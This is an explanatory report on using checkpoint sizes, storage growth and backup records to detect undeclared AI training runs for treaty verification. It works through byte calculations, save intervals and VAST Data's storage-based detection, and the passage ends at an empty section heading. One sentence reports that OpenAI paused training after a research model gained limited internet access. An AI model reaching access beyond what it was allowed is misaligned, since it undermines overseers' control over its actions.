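# Checkpoint sizes, storage growth and backup archives as evidence of undeclared AI training

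## What would storage be compared with, and what could the comparison show?

Companies that train large AI models save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, to disk during training. Checkpoints are big, and their size depends on the size of the model, so an inspector who suspects that a company has trained something it did not report has a reason to look at the company's storage. The inspector would compare the amount of data stored, how fast it grows, how much new capacity the company buys and what the backups contain with the list of computing jobs that the company provided. No published inspection regime includes this whole check. Engineers have measured some parts of it, and the rest is inference.

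### What training leaves on disk

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which together make up the model's weights. Training usually begins with random values. At every step, the chips run a batch of examples through the network, measure the error in the output, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. A large run repeats this a great many times. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "large-scale" only for work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

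Large training runs use so many machines that something often breaks, and a crash wipes out all the work since the last save. To resume where it left off, a run needs more than the weights. The usual training algorithms also keep running averages of recent corrections for every parameter, called the optimizer state. A full checkpoint holds both weights and optimizer state, at roughly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 12 to 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A weights-only file, which is enough to use a finished model, commonly takes about 2 bytes per parameter. Labs seldom need an old full checkpoint once newer ones exist, so they delete most of them as the run proceeds. This practice is called rotation, and the few checkpoints they keep are called milestone checkpoints.

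Checkpoint files can sit in several places. The drives inside the GPU servers (GPUs are the chips that do the training arithmetic) are fast but limited in size, and a lab may clear them between jobs. A shared file system serves all the servers in a cluster. Cloud object storage holds files in bulk at lower cost, perhaps in another region and on another company's equipment. Tape is cheap and slow, and suits backups and archives. One checkpoint may pass through several of these, and deleting the copy in one place leaves the others intact. All of them also hold a lot of other data, such as training text and video, users' conversations, logs, code and the output of old experiments.

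Storage would be compared with job records that originate in the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The scheduler's log typically gives each job's owner, start and end times, and number of GPUs. The lab gives the inspector the declared job records, which may be a straight copy of that log or may leave things out. An undeclared run is a training or research run missing from the declared records.

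### The inference, one step at a time

1. A large run saves checkpoints. This holds well for long runs on many machines, because a lab that saved nothing would lose everything at the first serious fault. It holds less well for research. An experiment of a few hours may end in a table of scores with no saved weights at all, and automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run experiments with little human help, could consist of thousands of such experiments.

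2. The checkpoints take up storage that the inspector can see. This is the weakest link. Rotation removes most full checkpoints while the run is still going, the lab may keep files somewhere the inspection does not reach, and compression or encryption can make a file smaller or harder to recognise. A count of what is on the disks today covers only what has survived until today. Storage telemetry, the storage system's own record of what each machine wrote, read and deleted, reaches further back. But the lab runs that system too.

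3. The declared jobs predict how much storage the lab should be using. For this the declaration has to give each model's parameter count, how often the job saved, and which copies the lab kept. A list of job names and GPU-hours predicts almost nothing. A declaration that overstates the size of its jobs raises the predicted amount, and a real excess then disappears underneath it.

4. The inspector subtracts. The unexplained bytes are the observed data minus the data that the declared jobs and the other known uses account for. The subtraction is only as good as the estimate of those other uses, and at a company with many products they may well outweigh the checkpoints.

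5. The lab explains the remainder, or cannot. Duplicate copies, a forgotten dataset and a badly kept inventory are all innocent explanations. For findings of this ambiguous sort Baker and colleagues propose a ladder of responses. The inspector starts by asking for clarification, then looks harder at the particular site or activity, then demands more intrusive access. In extreme cases the inspector may ask for a pause of the computing clusters while the investigation runs.

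An invented example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a lab holds 100 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Declared jobs account for 30 and other known uses for 66, which leaves 4 unexplained. If the figure for other uses could be wrong by a tenth, it could be wrong by 6.6 petabytes, which is more than the unexplained amount, so the excess isn't evidence of a hidden run. Now suppose there was a hidden run, and it kept twenty full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. They would take up 0.24 to 0.32 petabytes, about 0.3 percent of everything stored, which is too little for a comparison of totals to detect.

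Inspectors can make a crude check by comparing total storage volumes, or a much more precise one by matching individual files to declared jobs. A 12-terabyte set of files with the internal layout of a checkpoint needs an explanation, whatever the total volume, if no declared job was training a model of that size on the files' date. Matching files requires far more access, since the inspector needs at least a list of files with sizes and dates, and possibly a look inside them.

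Even checkpoints that clearly came from an undeclared run would reveal only some facts about it. The size of a full checkpoint gives the approximate number of parameters, and a series of dated checkpoints gives a minimum duration, but neither gives the amount of computation or the purpose of the run. Finding no such checkpoints would be weaker evidence still, because files are routinely deleted. A lab whose storage matches its declared jobs perfectly may have trained nothing else, or may have trained something and kept none of it.

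### Who would want to run it

The most obvious user of storage evidence is an inspector enforcing a limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a treaty that caps the total computation of a training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers both a cap and a rule that training runs need a licence. Storage evidence is better suited to checking the licence rule. A cap limits the number of arithmetic operations, but long and short runs of the same model leave checkpoints of the same size, so an inspector cannot tell from the files alone whether a lab broke the cap. Under a licensing rule, finding an unlicensed model of a certain size may be enough to show a violation.

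A second possible user would check limits on AI research. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the uses states might agree to forbid include research that could trigger uncontrolled AI development, and Baker and colleagues mention rules on compute-heavy algorithm experiments as a costly way to gain time. Storage is a poor way to check such limits because, as step 1 explains, small experiments need not leave weights behind.

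No organization yet exists to employ these inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties, sketches one that would use continuous monitoring as its routine method. It would inspect sites when a reading looks odd or a state asks for an inspection, and would also visit top-tier facilities regularly. The monitoring would use power-grid data, chip export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and voluntary telemetry. The list omits storage, but the voluntary telemetry could presumably include storage data, with inspectors visiting to examine the disks as a follow-up.

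Outsiders may want to test claims like two that AI companies made in autumn 2026. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote that smaller-scale research would continue.

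OpenAI's claim is easier to check against storage records. If the pause held, the telemetry for those days should contain no new full checkpoints from the largest models. Anthropic's claim allows other work to continue, so its storage systems would stay busy, and an inspector would have to tell permitted writes from those that would break the claim. Checkpoint size would help only partly, because further training of an existing large model can write checkpoints as big as a new model's. Amodei also announced, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Storage records would be even less useful for checking this, because read records could show which machines loaded the new weights during the wait, but not what the staff or the model then did with them.

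### Where it sits among published proposals

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into two parts. The first is checking whether the lab really ran the jobs it declared and whether those jobs obey the rules. The second is looking for undeclared use of known clusters and for clusters that nobody declared. A comparison of storage with job records belongs under undeclared use of known clusters. To detect such use, Baker and colleagues propose chips that log their own activity, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, and information from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

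Their accounting covers chips but not data, because high-end chips have few uses outside large-scale AI and take up a lot of room. They rate training data as only somewhat specific to large-scale AI, with a small physical footprint. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware is easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. In a calculation about something else, Baker and colleagues use a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. At that price, a 16-terabyte checkpoint would fit on eight drives costing $720 in total and small enough to fit in a coat pocket.

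That is a strong objection to any scheme that relies on storage alone. It is weaker for a cluster that inspectors already visit, where they can read the storage system's totals and logs. Chip accounting is also rough. Baker and colleagues note that the utilisation of an AI chip can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the workload and how engineers implement it, so the number of chips in use does not determine the amount of training. A second estimate based on storage records could reveal training that chip accounting misses.

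Chip accounting has one advantage that storage accounting lacks. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data center operator adds up the verified uses of its chips and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This works because an hour of chip time can be used only once. Deleting a file frees its disk space for reuse, so a lab can account for every byte it holds and still have used the same space for something else last month. Only a record of all writes, or a rule that forbids deletion for a set time, would give storage a comparable budget.

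Of the methods Scher and Thiergart list, power accounting is the most similar to the storage check. The inspector calculates how much electricity the declared chips should draw, measures what the site does draw, and treats a surplus as a possible sign of undeclared chips. They warn that the method is hard to apply where old chips run beside newer ones, or AI chips beside other kinds. The storage check has the same problem to a greater degree, because checkpoints share the disks with everything else the company keeps.

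These proposals do use saved weights, but to check whether a lab's declarations are true. Scher and Thiergart want data center operators to keep a registry of training transcripts, including the checkpoints and whatever else an inspector needs to replicate a run. They think operators could start such a registry in under a year. The inspector's staff would then re-run small segments on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match, a step they estimate would take one to five years to develop. Baker and colleagues describe the same test, with randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints as the start and end of each segment. The idea owes much to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for chips that log snapshots of the weights. The test can't detect a run that the lab never declared, because the inspector would have no checkpoints from it.

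There is little to report on storage itself. Baker and colleagues propose no checks on storage volume, storage purchases or backups, either in their main text or in their appendices on implementation and regime design. They discuss how a lab should store training data and users' prompts for later verification, and suggest keeping such data only briefly, perhaps for days, to protect confidentiality. Scher and Thiergart remark that joint monitoring of network traffic into and out of data centers may be desirable to reduce the risk that someone moves weights improperly, but they treat this as out of scope for that part of their report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, released a plain-language version, *Summary*, in March 2026. It recommends logging chip activity, re-running a sample of it, and classifying workloads by power draw and bandwidth,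 but does not list storage records. Harack and colleagues include a model registry and "model fingerprint attestation" among their further mechanisms. They judge that rules on data center computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

Wasil and colleagues do not mention storage or saved weights in their main text. Their inspectors would examine chip activity logs and the records of large training runs at data centers, and audit training transcripts at the developers' offices. They list "doctoring logs" as a way to evade data center inspections, and it applies to storage telemetry as much as to chip logs. A storage comparison adds a second set of records that has to be consistent with the first. A lab that leaves a run out of its job list also needs storage records, backups and purchase orders that fit the shortened list, and different people,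 sometimes at different companies, may keep these records.

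## How large is a checkpoint, and how much does one training run leave behind?

To predict how much storage a declared job should have used, an inspector needs to know how big one checkpoint is and how many the lab wrote and kept. The size follows closely from the parameter count, but the number depends on the engineers' choices, which differ a lot between published runs.

### From parameters to bytes

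One multiplication gives the size:

checkpoint size = number of parameters × bytes stored per parameter

During training, labs commonly hold the main copy of the weights as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also stores two numbers for every parameter, called the optimizer state. These are running averages of the parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, where a gradient is the correction computed from one batch of examples. Both runs discussed below use a variant called AdamW with the same settings. At each step, the new first average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new gradient, and the new second average is 0.95 times the old one plus 0.05 times the new gradient squared. The parameter moves in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients keep changing direction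 moves only a little.

A full checkpoint also stores the two averages, because they depend on earlier batches and can't be recomputed from the weights. The averages are usually 32-bit numbers too, so each parameter takes 12 bytes, 4 for the weight and 8 for the averages. A weights-only file omits the averages, and labs often store it in a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes per parameter.

The 2-byte figure closely matches the file sizes of published models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives parameter counts and file sizes for six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 379.167 billion parameters, which would take up 758.3 GB at 2 bytes each, and the paper lists its final weights at 758 GB. The other five also match to within rounding.

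The inspector needs the exact parameter count, because model names are imprecise. The team calls one of its small models 3.7B, but it has 5.06 billion parameters including the vocabulary tables, the matrices that turn pieces of text into numbers and back. Its weights take 10 GB, so an inspector who relied on the name would predict a file about a quarter too small, at 7.4 GB.

The figure of 12 bytes per parameter is harder to check, since companies rarely publish the size of a full checkpoint. It can be checked for Solar Open, a Korean and English model from Upstage, by combining two reports on the same training run. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the parameter count as 102.6 billion. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, whose software managed the jobs on the cluster, gives the storage traffic. The cluster had 63 machines with 504 GPUs, of which 60 machines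 with 480 GPUs did the training and three were spares. Lablup reports that each save wrote 20.55 GB per machine and 1,295 GB in total, or 12.6 bytes per parameter.

The result is probably above 12 bytes per parameter because of an error in the published total of 1,295 GB. That total is 20.55 GB multiplied by 63, but only 60 machines trained. Multiplying by 60 gives 1,233 GB, or 12.0 bytes per parameter. However, Lablup also describes 48 machines writing about 26 GB each and 12 machines writing about 2 GB each, which makes 1,272 GB and gives a result between the two. The true figure is therefore somewhere from 12.0 to 12.6, and the published numbers are not enough to settle it. This 5 percent difference hardly matters to an inspector, because the number of saves is far more uncertain.

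Upstage did much of the training arithmetic in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, but the checkpoints still took 12 bytes per parameter, so lower-precision arithmetic does not necessarily make checkpoints smaller. The cluster also held six copies of the training state in memory, one for each group of ten machines. Saving all six would have taken more than 7 TB per checkpoint, so the software evidently saved only one. Checkpoint size depends on the model and hardly at all on how many GPUs train it.

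A checkpoint can also reach 12 bytes per parameter with different contents. In NVIDIA's *Cut Checkpoint Costs with About 30 Lines of Python and NVIDIA nvCOMP*, the checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model holds 16-bit weights (2 bytes), the two averages (8 bytes) and 16-bit gradients (2 bytes). Saving the weights and gradients at 32 bits instead would bring the total to 16 bytes, the top of the usual range. The storage company VAST Data assumes 14 bytes.

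NVIDIA's example gives the total as 782 GB, but a footnote explains that these are binary units. In ordinary gigabytes the total is 840, so an inspector who divided 782 GB by 12 bytes per parameter would infer a model of 65 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The gap between binary and decimal units is 7 percent for gigabytes and almost 13 percent for petabytes. The Solar Open storage system holds two binary petabytes, or 2,252 TB. Someone who read that as 2,000 TB would miss 252 TB, which is enough space for about two hundred of the run's full checkpoints.

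### Running the formula backwards

Suppose an inspector finds a 1.3 TB folder that matches no declared job. Dividing its size by the bytes per parameter should give the number of parameters in the model, but the inspector does not yet know how many bytes each parameter takes.

| If the folder holds | Bytes per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit weights, both averages and 32-bit gradients | 16 | 81 billion |
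| 32-bit weights and both averages | 12 | 108 billion |
| 32-bit weights only | 4 | 325 billion |
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 650 billion |
| 8-bit weights only | 1 | 1.3 trillion |

The answers differ by a factor of sixteen, and they call for different responses. At 12 bytes per parameter, the folder is a save from a training run of a model about the size of Solar Open. At 2 bytes, it is a usable copy of a model six times larger, which may not be suspicious. Labs download other people's open models to test them, and those downloads normally contain weights without optimizer state. A folder that also contains the optimizer's two averages is much stronger evidence of training, since hardly anyone has a use for them except to continue training.

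The folder's contents usually show which row applies. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), almost all the bytes that training software writes are tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights and the optimizer state. A small header records each tensor's position in the file so that the software can reload it. In NVIDIA's sample code, each compressed tensor also carries its shape and number format. An inspector who has the names, shapes and formats can multiply the dimensions of each tensor and add up the results.

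This works well enough to reproduce published parameter counts. The largest K2-Horizon model is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The K2 Team lists the layer dimensions, from which the tensors follow:

| Part of the model | Shape of each matrix | How many | Parameters (billions) |
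|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 6,144 × 1,792 | 3 per expert, 192 experts in each of 58 layers | 367.82 |
| Attention | 6,144 × 6,144 and 6,144 × 1,024 | 2 of each in 61 layers | 5.37 |
| Vocabulary tables | 250,624 × 6,144 | 2 | 3.08 |
| Shared experts | 6,144 × 1,792 | 3 in each of 58 layers | 1.92 |
| Ordinary layers at the start | 6,144 × 16,384 | 3 in each of 3 layers | 0.91 |
| Routers | 6,144 × 192 | 1 in each of 58 layers | 0.07 |

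The sum is 379.17 billion, the published total. The same exercise on Upstage's layer dimensions gives 102.65 billion for Solar Open.

In a full checkpoint, each of these matrices comes with two more blocks of the same shape, one for each average, so the inspector can see whether optimizer state is present. The sizes of the tensors listed in the header, calculated from their shapes and number formats, should also add up to the size of the folder. If they account for only 400 GB of a 1.3 TB folder, the other 900 GB is data that the header doesn't list.

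Weights-only files of one model can differ considerably in size. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* is a compact version of the same large model, with the routed experts stored in an 8-bit format and the rest left at 16 bits. By the table above, the experts take about 368 GB and everything else about 23 GB, so the total should be roughly 390 GB, compared with 758 GB for the original. An inspector who assumed 2 bytes per parameter would infer 195 billion parameters and mistake it for a different model, but could correct the error by checking the number formats in the file.

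A search for single very large files would miss most checkpoint data, so an inspector has to add up whole folders. Gossman and colleagues report that common training software writes hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, because every GPU saves its own share. One tool they tested, TorchSnapshot, splits large tensors into 512 MB pieces by default and puts them in deeply nested folders. At that setting, a Solar Open checkpoint would be about 2,500 files, none of them unusually large.

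### Size and the amount of training

Long and short training runs of the same model leave checkpoints of the same size, because training changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

Checkpoint size is also a poor guide to how much computation each training step took. The K2-Horizon team trained a 32B and a 36B model on the same 22 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 32B model is a dense network that uses all its 32 billion main parameters on every token, while the 36B model is a mixture of experts that uses fewer than 5 billion at a time. The 36B model needed about a seventh as much computation, but its final weights take 75 GB, compared with 70 GB for the 32B model.

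Step counters help estimate how much computation a training run used, which is the quantity a treaty cap on training would limit. NVIDIA's sample code saves the step number next to the weights, since a run cannot resume properly without it. *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint* shows that OLMo-core, an open training library, even puts the step number in the folder name. An inspector who knows the step count and the number of tokens per step can multiply them to get the amount of training data. For the large K2-Horizon model, 450,000 steps of 33.6 million tokens make 15.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which for 23.6 billion active parameters gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

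Step counters can also mislead unintentionally. The K2 Team trained that model in two phases on different data, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps, and restarted the count from one for the second phase. The last pretraining checkpoint is therefore numbered 240,000, and an inspector who relied on that number would miss almost half the run. The team also discarded the optimizer state between phases, so the second phase started from the weights alone. It then raised the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move per step, gradually over 1,000 steps. A large checkpoint with a small step number may therefore come from the early training of a new model or from further training of an old one.

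After pretraining, the K2 Team averaged the last few checkpoints into one and continued training from it in four more stages of 3,500 to 32,500 steps each. An averaged checkpoint does not correspond to any single step. A step counter is reliable only as a lower limit. If it reads 240,000 and nobody has edited it, the run took at least that many steps.

### How often a run saves

Saving checkpoints more often can waste GPU time, because training may pause during each save, but it reduces the work lost in a crash. The Young/Daly formula is the standard way to balance the two, and Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives a version of it in a few lines.

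Let δ be the time that one save costs, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. The run loses δ out of every T to saving, a fraction δ/T. A failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. One failure every M hours then costs a fraction T/(2M). The total loss is

L = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, and so the best interval is

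T = √(2δM)

Lablup worked this out for Solar Open. Its records showed 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 training hours, which makes M about 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. Its monitoring took a reading only every 30 seconds, so it could not time the saves directly. Instead, it estimated δ from how many readings in a row showed heavy writing, and got 18 seconds for the main phase of training. The square root of 2 × 18 × 202,320 is about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes.

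In practice the run saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times the best interval. Saving took 0.22 percent of the time and failures lost another 1.98 percent, for a total of 2.2 percent. With saves every 45 minutes, the total would have been about 1.3 percent. Over 55 days the difference is around half a day of training, so there was little pressure to choose the best interval. The formula also treats failures as purely random, and Lablup notes that they were not. Operators sometimes stopped the run on purpose just after a save, when little work would be lost.

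The formula can mislead an inspector who uses it to predict how much data a run wrote. Under the formula, Solar Open would have saved about 1,760 times in 55 days and written 2.3 petabytes, but it saved only 523 times. Other figures differ even more. Epoch AI applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs with a failure roughly every three hours, and gets one save every four minutes. NVIDIA says most teams save every 15 to 30 minutes. At 30 minutes, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter example would write more than a petabyte a month.

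The interval can also change within a run. In Solar Open's second phase, when Upstage switched to longer stretches of text, it rose to 199 minutes, and in the third it fell to 81.5. Lablup attributes the rise to slower steps, which suggests that the software saved after a set number of steps rather than a set time. The main phase's figures fit this. Upstage reports a final speed of 7,200 tokens per second, which must be per GPU, since otherwise the run would have taken decades. Each GPU handled 28 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, so a step took about 16 seconds, and the main phase's interval of 133.5 minutes is almost exactly 500 steps. An inspector could predict when the saves fell from a declaration that gave the interval in steps and the time per step, but not from one that gave only an average interval in minutes.

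Future runs may write to storage less often. Epoch AI describes a method in which other GPUs keep a copy of each GPU's state in memory, so that a failed machine's replacement can read it from there. It notes that Google DeepMind described a similar strategy for its Gemini models. Runs would then need checkpoints in storage only for rarer events, such as a power cut or cluster-wide maintenance. In the formula, M becomes the time between those events. If they are ten times rarer than ordinary failures, and a save to storage takes the same time, the best interval is about three times longer. Labs would still have the checkpoints they keep for other reasons.

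### Rotation and milestones

Settings in the training software determine how much of a run's output remains after rotation. According to AMD's *Checkpoint management*, TorchTitan, the software that Upstage used, keeps only the ten most recent checkpoints by default. OLMo-core removes temporary checkpoints by default but keeps permanent ones, and engineers can choose particular steps at which to save extra permanent copies. ServiceNow's training library lets engineers set a maximum number of saves to keep and exempt every nth save from deletion. Another setting controls whether a save includes the optimizer state.

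The exempted saves are milestone checkpoints, which labs keep to measure how the model's abilities develop, to study training afterwards, or to publish. These uses mostly need only the weights, so a milestone may be a sixth of the size of a full checkpoint. The final save can also be smaller. In AMD's list, it contains only the model by default, stored in 32-bit numbers, and is a third of the size of the earlier saves.

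Two labs could train identical models on identical data and leave behind amounts of checkpoint data that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, only because two or three lines in their configuration files differ. If the declared job records include those lines, we can predict what should be on disk. At any moment during the run, the disks should hold the few most recent full checkpoints plus one milestone checkpoint for every fixed number of steps completed.

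### Two runs worked through

Lablup counted 523 checkpoint saves in the 55 days of the Solar Open run for which it had monitoring data. At 1,295 GB each, these saves total 677 TB, or 645 TB if the lower figure of 1,233 GB is right. Over the same period, the data on the storage system grew by about 513 TB, from about 450 TB to 963 TB, which Lablup attributes mainly to the accumulation of checkpoint files.

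If the whole increase consisted of full checkpoints, about 400 of the 523 were still on disk at the end, so Upstage was deleting very little. If Upstage had kept only the default of ten, they would have taken up 13 TB, and other data would have to account for the rest of the growth. Lablup does not publish a list of files, so other data may well be part of it. Synthetic training text probably explains little of the growth, because the 4.5 trillion tokens Upstage generated would take up only around 20 TB at four or five bytes per token, and some of that may have been on the system already.

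This is about the easiest case an inspector could hope for. The run had the storage system largely to itself and more than doubled the stored data in under two months, from 20 to 43 percent of capacity. The system was never close to full, and nobody was trying to keep the total down. A team with less room to spare would have had a reason to delete data.

Training the large K2-Horizon model probably left behind a much smaller share of the data it wrote. The figures here are estimates, because the K2 Team published its checkpoint policy but no storage measurements. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, deleted older ones over time, and kept milestones for evaluation, usually one every 5,000 steps. It held the main weights as 32-bit numbers and trained with AdamW, so a full checkpoint should be 379.2 billion × 12 bytes, or 4.55 TB. Under this policy, 450,000 pretraining steps would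 produce about 1,800 saves totaling 8.2 petabytes. The 90 milestones would take 410 TB as full checkpoints or 68 TB as 16-bit weights.

The third column adds the team's 32B model for comparison, assuming the same policy applied to it. That model trained for 1.1 million steps, more than the large model, but each of its checkpoints is less than a tenth of the size.

| | Solar Open | K2-Horizon 375B | K2-Horizon 32B |
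|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the figures | measured over 55 days | estimated from policy | estimated from policy |
| Size of a full checkpoint | 1.23–1.30 TB | 4.55 TB | 0.42 TB |
| Number of saves | 523 | about 1,800 | about 4,400 |
| Total written | 645–677 TB | 8.2 PB | 1.8 PB |
| Left on disk | up to 513 TB | 410 TB, or 68 TB as weights only | 92 TB, or 15 TB as weights only |

The estimate for the large model probably undercounts writes. The model's loss (the measure of its errors) kept jumping suddenly, so 40 times in pretraining the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the same stretch, writing some checkpoints twice. That count excludes resumes from the latest checkpoint. The deepest rollback was 4,217 steps in the first phase and 3,761 in the second. Even if all 40 had been that deep, the repeats would add only about 650 saves and 3 petabytes, for a maximum of around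 11 petabytes. Rollbacks also mean that a later save can have a lower step number. In a storage log, a save at step 196,250 dated after one at step 199,500 could look like a second run when it is an ordinary rollback.

How much stayed on disk is less certain. The milestone rule had exceptions. The team averaged four checkpoints from the end of pretraining that were 1,500 steps apart, and three of them fall outside the 5,000-step pattern. But the team has released only 68 checkpoints of this model across all stages of training, fewer than the 90 that the rule implies for pretraining alone. It may have kept more than it published, or deleted some milestones later. A scheduled job also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, and the K2 Team does not say how long it keeps those copies. If the job copied every save and nobody deleted the copies, the full 8 petabytes could be in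 cloud storage while the cluster's own disks hold a twentieth of that.

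## Can training runs be detected from storage records alone?

An inspector can predict which files a declared job should produce, but to find an undeclared job, the inspector has to search the storage records for traces of a run. A large run that saves regularly leaves a distinctive pattern in which many machines write terabytes of data within a few minutes, stop, and do it again at the next save. VAST Data searched its customers' storage systems for this pattern and found hundreds of training jobs without any view of the GPU servers. It has not published a comparison of those jobs with the customers' own records. The method probably works for large runs that nobody is hiding, but its error rate is unknown.

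### VAST Data's search

VAST runs the storage for many large clusters at AI cloud providers, which rent GPUs to AI developers. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analysed 40 production runs on 18 of these clusters. Each run used more than 1,024 GPUs, and together they wrote more than 85,000 checkpoints.

Lockwood, a technical strategist at VAST, used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, to work out which checkpoints belonged to the same run. Successive full checkpoints of one model are almost the same size, so the centre of each group gives the checkpoint size for that run. Runs averaged more than 2,000 checkpoints, so a few outliers make little difference. Lockwood then divided the checkpoint size by 14 bytes per parameter and estimated that the models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters.

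Lockwood puts the error in these estimates at about 15 percent either way, which is roughly what to expect if the true figure lies between 12 and 16 bytes per parameter. A model saved at 12 bytes would look 14 percent smaller than it is, and one saved at 16 would look 14 percent larger. But the margin doesn't cover a run that saves only 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. Its model would appear to be a seventh of its true size.

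One of the 40 runs trained a model of about 800 billion parameters, which at 14 bytes each makes a checkpoint of 11.2 TB. A new checkpoint reached the shared storage every 40 minutes, and the median one took 3.6 minutes to write, or about 52 GB per second. Writing therefore took 9 percent of the time, a share that Lockwood calls the overlap. The GPUs did not have to wait during those 3.6 minutes. In large runs, the servers usually copy the checkpoint to their own memory or drives first, then copy it to shared storage in the background while training continues.

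In almost all of the 40 runs, the median overlap was under 10 percent, so checkpoints appeared as short bursts with long gaps between them, which are easy for an inspector to pick out. Write speed ranged from 50 to 200 GB per second with no clear relation to model size, so an inspector has to estimate model size by adding up the bytes in a burst.

Lockwood's later talk, *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training* (2026), extended the search to 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, with models of 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. According to the slides, the program looks for moments when write traffic and the growth of stored data peak together. It joins peaks into a series if the intervals between them are within a factor of 1.5, and discards noisy ones. It then joins successive series into one job if their intervals are within a factor of two and no break lasts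 seven days or more.

The number of jobs a program detects can depend on such thresholds. In the Solar Open run, the save interval went from 133.5 minutes to 199 and then to 81.5. The first change, a factor of 1.49, is just small enough for the saves to count as a single series, but the second, a factor of 2.4, is too large. A program that compared each series only with the one before it would split the run into two jobs at the second change.

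The pattern is also less clear in the larger sample than in the first. The median overlap was 10.8 percent, but a quarter of the jobs were above 22 percent and the highest was 86 percent. A job that spends 86 percent of its time writing leaves hardly any gaps between bursts. Such jobs may be undercounted, because a search for separate bursts is likely to miss them.

### What VAST did not test

Lockwood's two follow-ups also lack a comparison with known runs. *LLM training in practice* (Lockwood, 2025), a supercomputing workshop abstract, summarises the 40 runs and mentions no validation. The 2026 slides describe the filters and the statistics but do not report how many of the 931 jobs a customer or cloud provider confirmed, or how many known jobs the program missed.

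The choice of clusters makes this gap more serious. The 2026 search covered only clusters that VAST already knew were for training, where a program that labels every regular series of bursts as training will usually be right. An inspector would be looking at clusters that the lab claims to use for something else, and false alarms would show up there. Lockwood also kept only jobs with a clean signal, from systems with a single customer or user. An AI lab's research cluster may have dozens of jobs writing at the same time, and their bursts could overlap or look like one faster series.

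Both searches left out clusters of 1,024 GPUs or fewer, which would exclude the Solar Open cluster. Smaller models are also harder to spot because their write bursts are short. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 98 GB, which a storage system can write within two seconds at 50 GB per second. Unless the system takes readings very often, that burst would look like a small rise in ordinary traffic.

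None of VAST's customers had a known reason to hide a run from their storage supplier. Research on detecting training from electricity use does cover hidden training, since *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on measurements of GPUs with training episodes hidden inside declared work for users. There are no equivalent measurements for storage.

VAST also has a commercial interest in the topic. It mocks rival vendors in its slides for claiming that slow storage leaves GPUs idle, and Lockwood's main conclusion is that training needs only modest storage speed. This is no reason to doubt the measurements, but they were meant to inform advice on how much bandwidth to buy. That advice would barely change if the program mistook a few backups for training runs, whereas each such mistake could lead an inspector to make a false accusation.

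The biggest limitation is that many checkpoints never reach shared storage. Lockwood infers from the traffic that labs write frequent checkpoints to the drives inside the GPU servers and copy only some of them to shared storage. The local copies usually survive a crash because most failures affect a single GPU or network link. Lockwood cites a finding by Meta's Llama team that only 5 percent of failures took out a whole server. The storage records therefore show the interval between copies, and the run itself may save much more often. This method would miss a run that never copied anything to shared storage. Keeping every checkpoint local is risky for a long run but quite practical for a short one.

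An inspector would also need the records of the right storage system. According to Lockwood's notes on checkpointing, ByteDance uses the file system HDFS and DeepSeek uses one called 3FS. VAST's records would contain nothing about checkpoints saved to either system. If a lab rents a cluster with VAST storage, an outside company has at least some of the records, so the inspector doesn't have to rely entirely on the lab's copy.

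### An older test with known answers

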